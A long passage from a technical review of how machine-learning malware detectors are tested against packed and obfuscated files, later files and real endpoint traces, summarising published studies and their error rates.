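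2. Balance each packer across the two classes. Packers fail on some programs, and they do not fail evenly. In the same study, the packer tElock worked on 30,049 malicious programs but only 5,235 harmless ones. A detector trained on all of these files would learn that a tElock file is malicious 85% of the time. Using 5,235 of each removes that clue. The training set also needs unpacked harmless files. When Aghakhani and colleagues replaced all of theirs with packed ones, the FPR on unpacked software rose from 3.18% to 16.24%.

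3. Leave out one packer, train on the others, and repeat until each packer has had its turn. Set the detection threshold and any cut-off for referral on files from the known packers, then leave them alone. In real use, nobody will have labelled files from a new packer to tune them on. As a control, train a second detector with the packer included and test it on other files from that packer. The control shows how much error packing causes even when the packer is familiar.

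4. Report packed harmless and packed malicious files separately. The harmless files give the FPR and the malicious files give the miss rate, which is 1 minus the TPR. For both, report how confident the wrong verdicts were, and show the worst packer as well as the average.

Average confidence is not enough for the last step. Suppose a detector misses 400 of 5,000 malicious files from a left-out packer, an overall miss rate of 8%, and the organisation accepts any verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9. If 300 of those misses reach 0.9, the silent miss rate is 6%. If only 20 do, it is 0.4%, and referral would catch the other 380.

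Sample size matters too, especially for detectors that must have few false alarms. With 5,000 harmless files, a false positive rate of 0.1% is five files, so a difference of two or three between packers could easily be chance.

### The reference experiment

The 2020 study by Aghakhani and colleagues is still the natural starting point, because the team controlled which packer produced which file. Their dataset has 392,168 programs in two parts. The "wild" part contains 50,724 real files, of which 4,396 are unpacked and harmless, 12,647 are packed and harmless, and 33,681 are packed and malicious. The "lab" part contains 341,444 files that the team made by packing the wild files with nine available packers and one of their own.

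They were unusually careful about labels. They discarded 4,113 files because their sources disagreed about whether they were malicious, and another 6,898 because it was unclear whether they were packed. They also dropped all 5,752 malicious files that looked unpacked, after manually checking 20 and finding that 18 were packed. The dataset therefore has no unpacked malware, so it cannot be used to test how a detector trained on both packed and unpacked malware would behave.

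The team represented each file as a list of 56,543 features, far more than EMBER uses. Many recorded whether the file contains a particular short run of bytes. The team tried several kinds of model and reported results for a random forest (many decision trees that vote on the verdict) because it did best in most experiments.

Two preliminary experiments show how easily such a model can learn to recognize the packer instead of the program. In the first, the team trained a forest to identify a file's packer, and it was right 99.99% of the time. In the second, they divided the nine packers into four "good" ones, used only on harmless training files, and five "bad" ones, used only on malicious training files. They then tested the forest on files with the pairing reversed. Accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57% over all the ways of dividing the packers. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the forest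 was classifying files almost entirely by their packer.

A milder version of this bias can arise unintentionally. A random forest trained on unpacked harmless files and packed malware had a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.64% on unpacked harmless files but 23.40% on packed ones. When lab-packed files replaced wild ones, the FPR on packed harmless files was 99.76%. It fell to 16.03% when all the harmless training files were packed too.

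### What happened to the left-out packers

For the main test, Aghakhani and colleagues trained on 5,235 harmless and 5,235 malicious files from each of eight packers, and tested on the same number of each from the ninth. The table compares the results with those of forests trained and tested on a single packer. These show what is achievable when the packer is familiar, though they are an imperfect control because the training sets differ in size and variety.

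| Packer | FPR, trained on it | FPR, left out | Misses, trained on it | Misses, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | 3.54% | 5.16% | 3.17% | 4.47% |
| MPRESS | 8.10% | 5.43% | 4.18% | 4.53% |
| Themida | 6.45% | 6.21% | 3.23% | 3.29% |
| PELock | 7.21% | 7.30% | 2.70% | 3.74% |
| UPX | 3.95% | 11.21% | 4.98% | 4.34% |
| Obsidium | 5.53% | 17.42% | 4.39% | 3.32% |
| tElock | 6.06% | 43.65% | 8.85% | 2.02% |
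| PECompact | 9.93% | 47.49% | 6.02% | 2.14% |
| kkrunchy | 9.38% | 83.06% | 6.93% | 2.50% |

Four packers made little difference when left out, two roughly tripled the FPR, and three made the detector useless on harmless files. The average FPR of 25% describes none of the nine packers well.

The miss rate barely changed, and for the three worst packers it fell. The detector caught 97.5% of the malware packed with kkrunchy, but it also flagged 83% of the harmless files packed with it. A test on malware alone would have shown only the first figure and made the detector look robust. Recall (another name for the TPR) on packed malware therefore means little without results on packed harmless files.

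The results may also somewhat overstate the forest's performance. Aghakhani and colleagues do not mention keeping all copies of a program on the same side of the train-test split, so the forest may have trained on copies of some test programs that were packed with other packers. Even the best rows are far from usable. If half of the 99,900 harmless files that reach the example company each day are packed, an FPR of 5.16% on them would cause about 2,600 false alarms a day.

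The team attributed the failures to particular features. In every round, the most important ones were traces of archive files stored among a program's resources. These traces are common in harmless programs, and most packers leave them readable, so the forest had learned to treat them as a sign of harmlessness. But most harmless files packed with tElock or PECompact lacked them. Only 181 of the tElock files and 1,095 of the PECompact files had them. With kkrunchy, the problem was version information, which the forest also relied on. The other packers usually keep it, but kkrunchy removes it.

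The same feature can also indicate malware under one packer and harmless software under another. The amount of initialised data that a file's header declares was the most useful header feature for every packer but UPX. Malicious files had higher values than harmless ones under kkrunchy, Obsidium, PECompact, tElock and Themida, and lower values under MPRESS, PELock and Petite. This reversal is concept shift in the strict sense, and it means that what a detector learns about the feature from one group of packers can be wrong for the other.

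### Moving between laboratory and real files

Leaving out one of nine well-known packers is a fairly easy test, because the other eight may resemble it. Aghakhani and colleagues ran a harder test by training on one part of the dataset and testing on the other.

When the forest was trained on real files and tested on lab-packed ones, it caught almost all the malware but had an FPR between 43.41% (Themida) and 100% (kkrunchy). When it was trained on lab-packed files and tested on real packed ones, its FPR was only 7.27%, but it missed 41.84% of the malware (the paper's introduction gives 41.98%). Malware authors often use custom packers, so the second result is probably the better guide to the risk of training on off-the-shelf packers. Missed malware is also more dangerous than a false alarm, because nobody gets an alert. However, the real and lab-packed files differ in more than their packers,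 so packing may not explain every miss.

A detector can fail to use evidence that remains useful on a new packer. In the first direction, when the team gave the forest only the Rich header, which records how a program was built, the FPR for Petite fell from 74.85% to 8.44%. For Obsidium and MPRESS, which usually remove that header, it rose to 100%. The full forest also had the Rich header but relied on other features that separated the training files better.

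Aghakhani and colleagues report confidence only for a forest trained on a balanced mixture that included the packers in the test. Its mean confidence was 0.89 on packed files it classified correctly and 0.68 on packed harmless files it wrongly flagged. For unpacked files, the figures were 0.93 and 0.58. A referral rule could use gaps of that size, but these errors were on familiar packers, where low confidence is most likely to reveal a mistake. The team did not report confidence for the 83% of kkrunchy files that were false alarms, or for the 42% of real malware that the forest missed, so their experiment does not show how many of these errors were made with high confidence. Anyone repeating the experiment should record confidence for these two groups first.

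### Complete encryption

All nine packers leave some traces of the original program. To see what happens without those traces, Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program with AES, a strong standard cipher, and adds the same wrapper code to every file. They trained a forest on 11,929 harmless and 11,929 malicious files packed this way, then tested it on 5,113 more of each. The detector was therefore tested on the same packer it was trained on.

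Accuracy was 72.67%, which surprised the team. The forest was using file size and overall entropy. Encryption does not hide a program's size, and the harmless programs in the collection tended to be bigger. Without those two features, accuracy fell to 56.85%. The remaining advantage over guessing came from byte runs and strings that the team had selected on a collection with more malware than harmless software. When they repeated the selection on a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

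Once the accidental clues were gone, the detector could not separate malicious files from harmless ones. A tester who stopped at the 72.67% result might have wrongly concluded that it could partly do so despite encryption. File size would be a poor basis for a verdict in a company whose harmless programs are small.

This is the case of a large λ in the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, and even training on the packer itself did not help. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that a classifier must then label every such file malicious, including all the legitimate software packed the same way.

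### Commercial products on packed files

Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten commercial antivirus products flagged 564 of them, or 92%. At least five of the six products described as using machine learning on static features alone flagged 553, or 90%.

In February 2019 the team ran a larger test of the same six products, using 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files from each packer, including the team's own packer. The FPR ranged from 67% to 92%. The products missed between 9% and 34% of the malware, so they flagged 66% to 91% of it, about the same range as for the harmless files. In all 60 combinations of product and packer, the shares of malicious and harmless files flagged differed by less than two percentage points. One product, for example, flagged 81.7% of the malicious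 PELock files and 81.5% of the harmless ones, so its verdict on these files carried almost no information about whether they were malicious.

VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products, and the versions it runs may be configured differently from those customers install. The test is also more than seven years old, so its results do not describe current products. A buyer can still repeat it easily by packing a few hundred known harmless programs with commercial packers and counting the alarms.

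### Evidence that packing does little harm

The largest study on the other side is *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, by Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023). They collected 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 malware families, and 16,611 harmless ones from a moderated software repository. Like Aghakhani and colleagues, they used a random forest and the same kinds of static features. They did not try to unpack any files, and the random forest's recall was 95.7%.

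Dambra and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.015 between a family's share of packed files and its recall, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and −1 or 1 a perfect one. If packing harmed detection, families with more packed files should have had lower recall, and with 670 families, a correlation of even 0.1 would have stood out. The ten families that the static model detected worst were mostly unpacked, with packed shares between 1% and 35%. Four of them were viruses that attach themselves to harmless programs.

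The forest weighted features differently for packed and unpacked files. Byte runs accounted for 49% of the total feature importance on unpacked files and 62% on packed ones, while instruction sequences fell from 23% to 8%. This is consistent with a packer hiding the code but leaving distinctive bytes elsewhere.

The result is solid, but it answers a narrower question than whether packing matters. Dambra and colleagues split the files at random, so every common packer appeared in both training and test data. Recall per family covers only malware, so it would not reveal errors on packed harmless software. They identified packing with tools that look for known packers, which found it in 22% of the malicious files. They call this a lower bound and accept that undetected custom packers may explain some of the hard families. Any such files were counted as unpacked, which would tend to pull the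 correlation towards zero.

The static model's recall fell to 81.5% on 18,000 files from 1,500 malware families absent from the training data. This drop concerns new malware in general, not new packers, but it shows that the model misses more malware when the test files don't resemble the training files.

### What reconciles the two results

The two studies' results differ little for packers that the detector has trained on. In the single-packer experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues, the forest missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of the malware, which is consistent with the 4.3% that Dambra and colleagues report for packed and unpacked files together. The severe failures occurred when the packer was missing from the training data or when encryption hid everything.

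How much a packer encrypts explains much of the remaining variation. UPX was by far the most common packer in the 2023 data, on 14% of all malicious files. Aghakhani and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on UPX files from imported functions alone, since UPX keeps one import from each library that the original program used. Imports were useless for tElock, Themida and kkrunchy. Instruction sequences alone gave 89% accuracy on Petite files but about 50% on Obsidium, tElock and Themida files. Headers and section properties gave accuracy above 90% for all nine packers.

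How hard a packer is for a human to analyze is a poor guide to how well a detector will handle it without having trained on it. Dambra and colleagues count Themida among the highly sophisticated packers, yet leaving it out of training did not hurt the random forest's performance, because the remaining traces resembled those of the other packers.

A detector can thus do well on a familiar packer that leaves traces. It may do well or very badly on an unfamiliar one, depending on whether the traces it relies on survive. If a packer encrypts the file completely, the detector fails whether or not the packer is familiar. Training on files from more packers should help with unfamiliar ones, but a vendor cannot promise that it will help with the next packer without testing the detector on it.

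### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), Mohammed and Zhang looked more closely at what detectors learn from packed files. They drew six sets of 8,792 files from the wild part of the 2020 dataset. Half of each set was packed malware, and the other half was harmless software, of which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% was packed, depending on the set. They trained neural networks on each set and used a tool called TRUSTEE to build a small decision tree that imitates each network. They then looked up each tree's most important features in the files.

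When none of the harmless files were packed, the networks' top feature in four of five runs was a four-letter string that an ordinary compiler leaves in unpacked code. It occurred in 69% of the harmless files and about 8% of the packed malware. When the harmless files included packed ones, the top features were instead fragments of digital certificates, and they remained so even when every file was packed. Mohammed and Zhang judged 85 to 90% of the important features to be traces of packing, file metadata or text, with no direct bearing on what the program does. XGBoost, a different type of model, relied on the same kinds of features.

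The networks were more than 90% accurate throughout, so high accuracy did not depend on learning behaviour. Balancing packed and unpacked files did not make them learn it either; they relied on other clues instead. Some of those clues are reasonable evidence. A certificate identifies a publisher, and malware has one less often, but this clue is misleading when a harmless program lacks a certificate or a malicious one carries one. The researchers held no packer out of training, and the importance scores describe the imitation tree, so the study explains how a detector could fail on a new packer but does not measure how often it does.

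Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues (2026), in *Delphi Scanner*, measured the effect of packing by testing their detector on packed and unpacked versions of the same malware. The detector is a neural network that reads a program's imported functions in order, and it was 95.35% accurate on an ordinary test set. They collected 106 malicious files packed with UPX and unpacked each one. Recall was 97.16% on the unpacked versions and 92.08% on the packed ones.

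Pairing is a good design because the two groups differ only in the packing. But the five-percentage-point gap amounts to only five or six files. The second percentage also does not correspond to a whole number of files out of 106, so the detector may not have scored every packed file. UPX is among the easiest packers, and Brahimi and colleagues had removed files with too few readable imports from their main dataset, which probably excluded many of the heavily packed ones. Above all, they tested no harmless UPX files. Recall on malware would be high whether some information about the program survived packing or the network treats UPX itself as suspicious.

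One way to reduce the errors that packing causes is to train a detector to recognise packing as well as malware. ViPER, an image-based detector, does this and uses its estimate of whether a file is packed to adjust the malware score. Qaiser and colleagues trained it on 140,000 images and tested it on 30,000. It recognised packing almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.9949, while its AUC for malware was 0.9260. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. At a false positive rate of 1%, ViPER detected 46% of the malicious files.

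Learning about packing raised ViPER's AUC by only 0.0016, from 0.9244 to 0.9260. A second training run of the complete model, made to check its settings, scored 0.9280, so two runs of the same design differed by more than that gain. Changing the strength of the adjustment sevenfold moved the AUC by at most 0.0006. Qaiser and colleagues included packed and unpacked files of both classes in every part of the data, but they did not report separate error rates for packed and unpacked files or test on a packer held out of training. ViPER may handle packed files better than other detectors do, but the published figures cannot show whether it does.

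The fourth recent study, *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, did use an unfamiliar packer, but its two networks have an easier task. They decide whether a file is packed, regardless of what it contains. Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Lashkari trained them on 9,420 packed and 9,420 unpacked files. The harmless packed files came from 26 packers, and the malicious ones came from six of those 26. Both networks were about 96% accurate on ordinary test files.

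The researchers then tested the trained networks on 2,866 harmless programs packed with an altered packer absent from the training data, along with 3,661 unpacked ones. Detect-It-Easy, the signature tool that supplied the packing labels for ViPER, did not recognise the altered packer in any file. Both networks still identified many of the packed files, and VGG16 missed fewer than DenseNet121. The researchers plot individual predictions but give no error rate, and they tested only one unseen packer.

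Even so, a network can detect packing where a signature tool finds none, and an operator could use that to decide which files need a sandbox. Packing cannot be the only criterion, because a company with as much packed harmless software as the ViPER collection would send most of its files for analysis.

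## Testing a detector on other datasets, later files and real machines

Leaving one packer out of training changes a single, known property of the test files. In use, the files come from other sources, are newer than the training data and, if the detector is behavioural, run on machines unlike those that produced its training traces. A tester can imitate these changes with files from another source, files from a later date, or traces from another environment. These tests are closer to real conditions, but a bad result is harder to attribute to obfuscation because much else has changed too.

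### Files from another source

Vieira and colleagues trained static detectors on EMBER and BODMAS, a collection of about 134,000 Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020. They then tested them on four other public datasets that use the same 2,381 EMBER features. TRITIUM contains threats collected from working systems in 2022. INFERNO contains malware made with the tools that security testers use to imitate attackers. SOREL-20M describes about 20 million files from 2017 to 2019. ERMDS, a 2022 dataset built to test detectors on obfuscated malware, covers source-code obfuscation, obfuscation of compiled programs, and packing.

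The best detector on held-out files from the training collections was a pair of LightGBM models, the type of tree model used with EMBER, working from the 384 most useful features:

| Test files | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS | 97.50% | 91.25% | 99.84% | 98.27% |
| TRITIUM | 96.28% | 81.10% | 99.79% | 98.22% |
| INFERNO | 86.47% | 81.91% | 97.72% | 92.30% |
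| SOREL-20M | 35.46% | 14.78% | 94.92% | 83.50% |
| ERMDS | 9.36% | 2.97% | 55.03% | 83.73% |

On ERMDS the detector did barely better than random guessing, with an AUC just above 50%. Yet its F1 was 83.73%, slightly higher than on SOREL-20M, where its AUC was 95%.

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If 71.7% of the test files are malicious, a detector that flags every file has 100% recall and 71.7% precision, so its F1 is 2 × 0.717 / 1.717, or 83.5%. The trained detector's F1 was about 0.2 percentage points higher.

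The 71.7% figure assumes that the malicious and harmless columns in the published table are swapped, which is almost certainly the case. Vieira and colleagues list ERMDS as 30,229 malicious and 76,662 harmless files, which would make it 28% malware. *Efficient Malware Detection with Optimized Learning on High-Dimensional Features* (Choudhary, Pawar and Haribhakta, 2025) instead lists 86,685 malicious and 30,455 harmless files before removing duplicates. The reported scores also fit only a mostly malicious dataset. With 28% malware, the reported F1 of 83.73% would require a TPR of at least 72%, and an FPR of no more than about 15% even if the detector caught all the malware. Any detector that achieved this would have an AUC of at least 72%, but the reported AUC is 55%.

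Age is unlikely to explain the detector's failure on ERMDS, because TRITIUM is also from 2022 and the detector handled it well. Obfuscation may not explain all of the failure either, because a change of source can greatly lower the TPR on its own, through a different mix of malware, different harmless software or different labelling. The TPR fell from 97.50% to 35.46% on SOREL-20M, whose files are no newer than the training data and were not selected for being obfuscated. Those files are not inherently hard to classify, since Vieira and colleagues cite a TPR above 90% at 0.1% FPR for models trained on SOREL-20M itself. Obfuscation probably accounts for much of the further drop on ERMDS, but the study doesn't measure how much. That would take a test on the same programs before obfuscation, with separate results for the three parts of ERMDS.

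A change of source can also make a detector's threshold unsuitable even though it still ranks files well. Choudhary and colleagues tested a similar LightGBM detector on TRITIUM and obtained an AUC of 99.79%, but the detector missed 8% of the malware and its accuracy was 95.31%. With an AUC that high, a different threshold would have done better. An operator can find one with a modest number of labelled local files, but no threshold will make a detector with an AUC of 55% useful. A tester should report the AUC, along with the TPR and FPR at the threshold the operator will use.

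### The cost of training on obfuscated files

Adding obfuscated files to the training data can make a detector much worse on some other datasets. Vieira and colleagues added ERMDS and repeated the tests. For LightGBM, the TPR at 1% FPR barely changed on TRITIUM (from 96.28% to 95.96%) or INFERNO (from 86.47% to 86.18%). On SOREL-20M it fell from 35.46% to 6.04%, and the AUC fell from 94.92% to 65.42%. At 0.1% FPR, the detector caught 0.19% of the malware.

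The best TPR of any model tested on SOREL-20M fell from 54.64% to 25.40% when ERMDS was added to the training data, so the drop was not specific to LightGBM. The added files were a small part of that data, making up about 11% of the training files in the split that Choudhary and colleagues made from the same three datasets.

Vieira and colleagues suggest that obfuscated files make each class more varied, which narrows the gap between malicious and harmless files. Alternatively, the model may have learned to treat features peculiar to ERMDS as signs of malice, because nearly three quarters of ERMDS files are malicious, whereas EMBER's labelled files are split equally. Harmless SOREL-20M files that shared those features would then get high scores. The study tests neither explanation.

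It also doesn't measure how much the extra training helped. For the detector trained on ERMDS files, Vieira and colleagues report only a score on a pooled test set, with no separate result on ERMDS files. A pooled score can be high even if the detector does badly on those files. Choudhary and colleagues, for example, report 97.52% accuracy on a pooled test set of 231,023 files, of which 19,609 came from ERMDS. That leaves about 5,700 errors. If all of them were on ERMDS files, accuracy there would be 71%, no better than flagging every file as malware.

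So the evidence shows a drawback on one dataset, but the benefit is unknown. This is not a reason to avoid training on obfuscated files, since a detector can fail badly on files from a packer that was missing from its training data. But a developer should add obfuscated harmless files along with the malicious ones, keep a separate test set for each source, and compare the old and new detectors on the organisation's own files before replacing the old one.

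### Files from a later date

A random split puts files from every period into both the training and the test data. Ceschin and colleagues point out that the model is then trained on examples of future threats, which are not available to a detector in use. Malware comes in families of related programs, so a single early sample from a family in the training set can be enough for the model to recognise the rest.

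Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed rules for avoiding this, and Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version, tested them on a larger collection. There are three rules:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same dates. Otherwise a model can separate them by age, for instance by noticing which version of a programming interface they use.
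3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share that the detector will meet in use.

Kan and colleagues applied the rules to 259,230 Android applications from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested two established detectors, the linear model Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. Both detectors' F1 scores depended heavily on how the files were split and what share were malware. In ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the files at random into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine, Drebin's F1 was 0.85. When they trained it on files from 2014 and tested it on files from the next four years, its F1 was 0.47. DeepDrebin's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.36. With a random split and 90% malware in both the training and test data, both detectors had an F1 of 0.98.

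The gap between 0.85 and 0.47 somewhat overstates the effect of training on files newer than the test files, because cross-validation also trains on nine tenths of five years of data instead of one year. A fairer comparison uses the same amount of training data in both cases.

Most of the loss came from missed malware. Over the first two test years, Drebin's monthly precision averaged 0.85 while its recall averaged 0.49. Its alarms were usually right, so the people handling them would have had little reason to distrust the detector.

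To summarise performance over time, Kan and colleagues use the area under time, or AUT. If P(k) is a measure such as F1 in test period k, and there are N periods, then

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ ½[P(k) + P(k + 1)], summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

For monthly F1 values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the AUT is (0.85 + 0.60)/2 = 0.725. A detector that scored 0.725 every month would have the same AUT, so reports should include a month-by-month plot beside it. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over all 48 months, but 0.75 over the first three and 0.14 over the last three. The figure for the first three months is the most relevant to an organisation that retrains every quarter.

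The third rule matters even if the detector does not change. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has an F1 of 94% on a test set that is half malware, 90% on one that is 10% malware, and 73% on one with 55 harmless files for every malicious one. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) includes the 55-to-1 ratio in its test plan and describes it as close to reported figures for company computers.

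The same plan is a useful model for a Windows test. It orders files by the week they were first submitted to VirusTotal. It reserves the last weeks of the training period for setting thresholds and calibrating confidence, and uses the test weeks only for testing. It then runs an identical detector on one random split of the same files to show how much a random split inflates the result. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that a developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that does best in the test period has tuned it to that period, even if all the training data are older.

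### How much dates can explain

The Android figures are a poor guide to how fast a Windows detector decays. Kan and colleagues themselves found the shift less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a detector based on EMBER features had an F1 of 0.948 on files from June to September 2023 and 0.905 on files from June to December 2024. This steady decline of about four points is much smaller than the losses on SOREL-20M or ERMDS. Most of the harm in a particular organisation may come from its files being different from the training files, with less coming from their being newer.

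A detector's score can be unreliable even when the test follows all three rules. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets that follow the rules and cover the same years, 2014 to 2018. All five detectors they tested scored higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent. APIGraph counted an application as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, while Transcendent required only 4. The higher threshold tends to leave malware that is easier to detect. APIGraph also took its malicious and harmless applications from different sources. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced old ones, but APIGraph showed no such trend.

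The dates themselves can be wrong. Transcendent relies on a date stored inside each application, which attackers can change and which Android's development tools have removed by default since 2016. Build dates also misplace old malware that is still in circulation, which industry contacts confirmed to Chow and colleagues is common. For malicious applications published on Google Play in 2023, Chow and colleagues found that the date of first submission to VirusTotal followed the order of publication no better than randomly assigned dates did. They recommend publication dates for modelling an app market. A company testing a Windows detector has no such market, but it can often use the date when each file first appeared on its own machines, which is better.

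A test on later files measures the combined effect of everything that has changed since training, including new malware families, compilers, packers and harmless software. Chow and colleagues cite earlier work that found new families to be a major cause of the shift in Transcendent. To estimate obfuscation's effect, a tester can sort the later malware by whether its family was in the training data and whether its packer was. If the detector misses old families in new packers much more often than old families in old packers, obfuscation is the likely cause. If it misses new families about equally often in old and new packers, the malware itself has changed. This method needs reliable packer and family labels, which are hard to get for the files that matter most.

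### Traces from real machines

Kaya and colleagues measured how much performance behavioural detectors lose when they move from sandboxes to endpoints. They used traces that a commercial security vendor had recorded on customers' Windows machines in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. These were about a million traces from 26,000 programs, about 900 of them malicious. The vendor's earlier checks had not reached a clear verdict on any of these programs. For comparison, the team gathered traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones, which also follows the first rule of TESSERACT.

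| Training traces | Test traces | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | 17% |
| Sandbox, with improved training | Endpoint | 22% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | 49% |
| Endpoint, with improved training | Endpoint | 52% |

These results are for the best of three model types, a network that counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace. The two more elaborate types did worse on endpoints.

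Even the 17% is optimistic, because the endpoint data contained so few malicious programs that Kaya and colleagues chose the best model settings on the test set itself. When they chose the settings using the training sandbox, as a developer without endpoint data would have to, the TPR on endpoints was 11%. They recommend choosing settings on a second sandbox not used in training, which raised the TPR to 14%.

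The figures apply only to programs that reach the last stage of a product's checks. If static methods stop 95% of malware and a behavioural detector catches 49% of the rest, the whole product catches about 97.5%. If the detector catches only 17% of the rest, the product catches about 95.9%. The vendor may therefore advertise a high detection rate while the behavioural stage misses most of the malware that reaches it.

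### Why sandbox results did not carry over

Part of the drop comes from programs that are harder to classify. When Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox test set to match the endpoint set's mix of malware families, the TPR fell from 93% to 63%, even though the programs still ran in the sandbox. Nearly a quarter of the endpoint malware belonged to no identifiable family, against 5% in the sandbox set, and the detectors did especially badly on this malware. The harmless programs were also harder to classify. Almost 8% of them came from Microsoft, and nearly all of those were Windows Defender updates, which make the same sort of sensitive changes to a machine as malware.

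Some of the labels were also doubtful. Six of the 19 training programs from the game company Roblox were labeled malicious because more than five antivirus products had flagged them, but none of the 29 Roblox test programs were. The model learned to associate Roblox programs with malware, and flagging them in the test set then counted as an error. Many studies discard files on which antivirus products disagree. Doing so here would have raised the endpoint-trained detector's TPR from 49% to 67% without improving the detector.

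The environment accounts for more of the drop. Programs behave much the same way each time they run in one sandbox, but differently on different people's machines. Roblox's launcher, for example, either downloads game files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. In one of the sandboxes, the launcher created a log file and stopped, probably because the sandbox had no internet connection. Training data from that sandbox therefore contains no example of the launcher starting a game.

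Sandboxes also leave their own marks in the traces. One sandbox had Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser, installed. Malware that attaches itself to other programs did so to the browser, so Sogou appeared in the traces of 9% of the training programs from that sandbox, all of them malicious. On endpoints, it appeared in the traces of 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Spotify left a similar mark in the other sandbox. The team found more than 100 such marks, each of which a model can learn as a near-perfect sign of malware even though it doesn't indicate malware outside that sandbox.

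### Malware that stays inactive in a sandbox

Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40 to 80% of malware uses at least one technique for avoiding analysis in a sandbox, such as stopping early. The resulting traces are labelled malicious but contain little or no malicious behaviour. They are also short, and very short traces in the sandbox data came mostly from malware, so the model learned to treat short traces as suspicious.

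This rule fails on endpoints because the same malware runs in full there, and many harmless programs also do very little. About a fifth of endpoint traces had fewer than 10 actions, and malware was no more common among them than among longer traces. The improved model's TPR was 15% on these short traces, compared with 20% on all endpoint traces.

The team took the 30 malware families that appeared in both test sets and separated out the nine whose sandbox traces were shorter than their endpoint traces, a rough sign of evasion. In the sandbox, the detector caught 90% of the malware from these nine families and 83% of the rest. Each group had about 2,900 programs, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, and it means evasion made the sandbox results look better. On endpoints, the detector caught 20% of the evasive group and 23% of the rest, but the evasive group had only 49 programs, so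 this gap amounts to one or two files and could easily be chance.

A developer can look for the problem without endpoint data by plotting the model's average score against trace length. If the shortest traces get the highest scores, the model has probably learned that stopping early is a sign of malware.

None of this measures the effect of packing. Kaya and colleagues could find the original files for fewer than 10% of the endpoint programs, so they could not tell how many were packed. Obfuscation may well be why many of these programs got past the static checks, but the fall from 95% to 17% is evidence about harder programs and changed environments and shouldn't be quoted as the effect of obfuscation.

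### What improved the results

Three changes to training helped a little. The first, resampling the sandbox training data to match the mix of malware families seen on endpoints, raised the TPR from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving every family equal weight instead, a standard technique for making models more robust, lowered it to 15.9%.

The team replaced the endpoint-trained detector's training labels of 0 and 1 with intermediate values when antivirus products disagreed. A program flagged by d products got the label (d/20)^0.75, capped at 1, so one flagged by five products got 0.35. This reduces the penalty for being unsure about a file whose label may be wrong. The new labels raised the TPR from 49.5% to 50.6%.

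They then trained both detectors to produce similar internal representations for two traces of the same program, taken from two sandboxes or two endpoints, to discourage them from relying on features specific to one environment. This raised the sandbox-trained detector from 17% to 21.6% and the endpoint-trained one from 49% to 51.8%. The first gain is probably real, but the second could be luck, because the test set had about 400 malicious programs, so one percentage point is about four programs, and the team had chosen settings on that same set.

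Training on endpoint traces helped far more than any of these methods, and adding more traces helped further. In a version of the experiment that used two traces per program, the TPR was 35% with a quarter of the endpoint training data, 41% with half and 46% with all of it. If each doubling kept adding five or six points, even a vendor with many times more data would remain well short of 95%. When only a few endpoint traces were available, training on sandbox data first and then adjusting the model's last layer on the endpoint traces gained 3 to 5 points over training on the endpoint traces alone.

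### Why referring unfamiliar traces helped little

If the detector could recognise the traces it was likely to get wrong, an organisation could accept its low TPR and send those traces for analysis. Kaya and colleagues tried this with ReAct, a method that scores how far an input departs from the training data. They set the cut-off so that the detector would refer a chosen share of ordinary sandbox traces, then applied it to endpoint traces:

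| Sandbox traces referred | Malicious endpoint traces referred | Harmless endpoint traces referred | TPR on accepted endpoint traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.1% | 20.5% | 20.2% |
| 15% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 25.6% |

Even after referring two thirds of the malicious traces, the detector caught only about a quarter of the rest. The shift was milder on traces from the second sandbox, where the stricter setting gave a TPR of 88.3% but referred more than half of all traces.

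The score measures unfamiliarity, and nearly everything on an endpoint is somewhat unfamiliar to a model trained in a sandbox. Harmless programs also behave differently there, so the score flags them too. The Roblox launcher's endpoint traces, for example, were consistently referred. Kaya and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on gradual change in malware, where malicious files were referred far more often than harmless ones. Some malware looked familiar enough to avoid referral and also got a low score from the detector.

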